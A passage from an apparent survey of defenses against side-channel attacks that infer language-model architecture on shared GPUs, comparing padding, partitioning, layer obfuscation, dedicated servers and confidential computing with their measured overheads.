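| Padding memory use to 256 MB (Song, Cao and colleagues) | 96% accuracy | 47% accuracy | Not measured |
| Separate memory controllers (Song, Cao and colleagues) | Reads delayed by 336 nanoseconds | Reads delayed by 0.3 nanoseconds | Not measured |

All the accuracies are for choices between two options, so random guessing would score 50%. Separate MIG partitions stopped the timing method that Fu and colleagues used, but the attacks by Gu and colleagues and by Nazaraliyev and colleagues work across partitions.

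The two padding tests most resemble the obfuscation in earlier sections. Fu and colleagues ran theirs on a reprogrammable chip instead of a GPU. They replayed the activity from a record of which experts a model had used and measured the chip's power consumption. Keeping the activity constant hid the difference between the two versions, but more than doubled the number of cycles in which the circuits were active.

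Song, Cao and colleagues padded an artificial workload's memory use so that a small job touched as many pages as a large one. They then retrained the attacker on padded traffic, a test that most obfuscation papers omit. The attacker's accuracy fell to 70% with 64 megabytes of padding and to chance with 256. They don't claim that the padding has low overhead, since they haven't measured its effect on a real service. Padding the number of pages also doesn't hide differences in bandwidth.

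Gu and colleagues propose two defenses but test neither. The owner could run a second program that produces random delays, or merge the model's work into fewer, longer kernels. Merging is the opposite of NeurObfuscator's selective fusion. On these GPUs, every extra kernel launch would give the observer another signal. Kim and colleagues suggest giving all programs turns of equal length, which would hide how long each one needs, but this is also untested.

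### No test of layer-level obfuscation on a transformer

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to split, widen or insert layers in a transformer and then measure how well an observer can recover the architecture from a side-channel trace. NeuroShield's 2025 tests included language models, but the attacker analyzed the compiled program instead of a trace.

In principle, many of the changes would carry over to large language models. For example, an owner could insert an extra block whose last weights are all zero, similar to NeurObfuscator's skipping.

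The overhead would be high compared with the budgets in earlier experiments. Adding one block to a 32-block model increases the work by about 3%, already more than NeurObfuscator's 2% budget, and raises the block count only to 33. Doubling the count would roughly double the latency and the memory needed for the weights. Splitting existing layers would add less overhead, but it would create more kernels and might interfere with the fused kernels that make serving fast.

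Inserting a single layer inside a block, as NeurObfuscator's deepening does, is more awkward. Llama models use the SiLU (swish) activation function, so the owner would have to omit the second activation or disguise it, as Zhou and colleagues did in ObfuNAS.

The repetition in a transformer would also help an attacker undo the changes. If the owner altered only one of 32 identical blocks, it would stand out from the other 31. If the owner altered all of them in the same way, the attacker would only have to work out the changes once. Giving every block different changes would avoid both problems, but an attacker who expects the original blocks to be identical could look for a single design that could have produced all 32 altered versions.

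### Dedicated hardware

Renting a whole server prevents other customers from observing a model from the same machine. Jain and colleagues point out that this is already common for large models, which need so much memory that they leave no room for other customers. The risk is greater for small models on shared GPUs, but a dedicated server is expensive for customers who run them. Someone who needs a seventh of a GPU would pay about seven times as much for a whole one, if prices are proportional to size, and more for a server with several GPUs.

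Renting a whole GPU may not be enough, as the cross-GPU leak shows. If the provider can't offer a whole server, it could assign customers to GPUs with different memory controllers. In that study, this reduced the delay by a factor of about a thousand, but it only works on servers with more than one controller.

On a dedicated server, other customers have no account from which to read the GPU's power draw and temperature. The model's work still affects both, and Chaudhuri and colleagues used that link to identify the structure of transformers. A dedicated server doesn't protect against the company that operates it or someone with physical access.

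### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect a model even from the server's operator. The hardware isolates the program and its data from the rest of the system, and can prove to the model's owner that it is running the expected software. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organizations used confidential computing in production and another 57% said theirs were testing it.

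NVIDIA's recent GPUs can encrypt data on the PCIe connection and on the direct links between protected GPUs. This would stop someone with a probe from reading the weights as they load. According to *CloakLM*, the GPU's own memory remains unencrypted because decrypting the weights on every pass would take too long. The hardware controls which programs can read that memory, but an attacker who gets around those controls could read the unencrypted weights. CloakLM's page shuffling is meant as a second defense against such an attacker.

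Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing adds about 10% to 20% to latency, while *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on an H100. Latency and throughput are different measures, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. Both are higher than CloakLM's overhead when it shuffles only at startup, but confidential computing protects against far more attackers. Both are also well below the 37% that NeurObfuscator added in Ahmadi and colleagues' tests.

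Encryption hides the data, but not how long a kernel runs, how much power the GPU draws or how much the model slows down other programs. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during text generation as one of six open problems. Confidential computing does remove some of an observer's tools. Gu and colleagues note that secure configurations disable NVIDIA's profiler, which supplied the detailed measurements in most earlier experiments, but their own attack needs only timing.

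According to NVIDIA's documentation, using MIG and confidential computing together mitigates cache attacks. Gu and colleagues couldn't check this because NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary driver. Confidential computing might also weaken the cross-GPU leak if the system copies encrypted data through an intermediate buffer on the way to main memory, because Song, Cao and colleagues saw no signal when data took that route.

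Owners without a protected GPU can run the sensitive parts of a model on a protected processor and the rest on an ordinary GPU. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025), which is intended for personal devices, does this with a four-layer version of LLaMA-2. Each token took 118 milliseconds, compared with 57 on the GPU alone and 554 entirely on the protected processor.

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for shared cloud GPUs. The protected processor mixes the data with a new random mask for every batch, then sends the GPU only some of the largest matrix multiplications in attention. The masking hides users' prompts from someone who can read the GPU's memory. Such masks change the numbers in a matrix but normally not its dimensions, so an observer could still learn the sizes of those layers from the time and memory they use.
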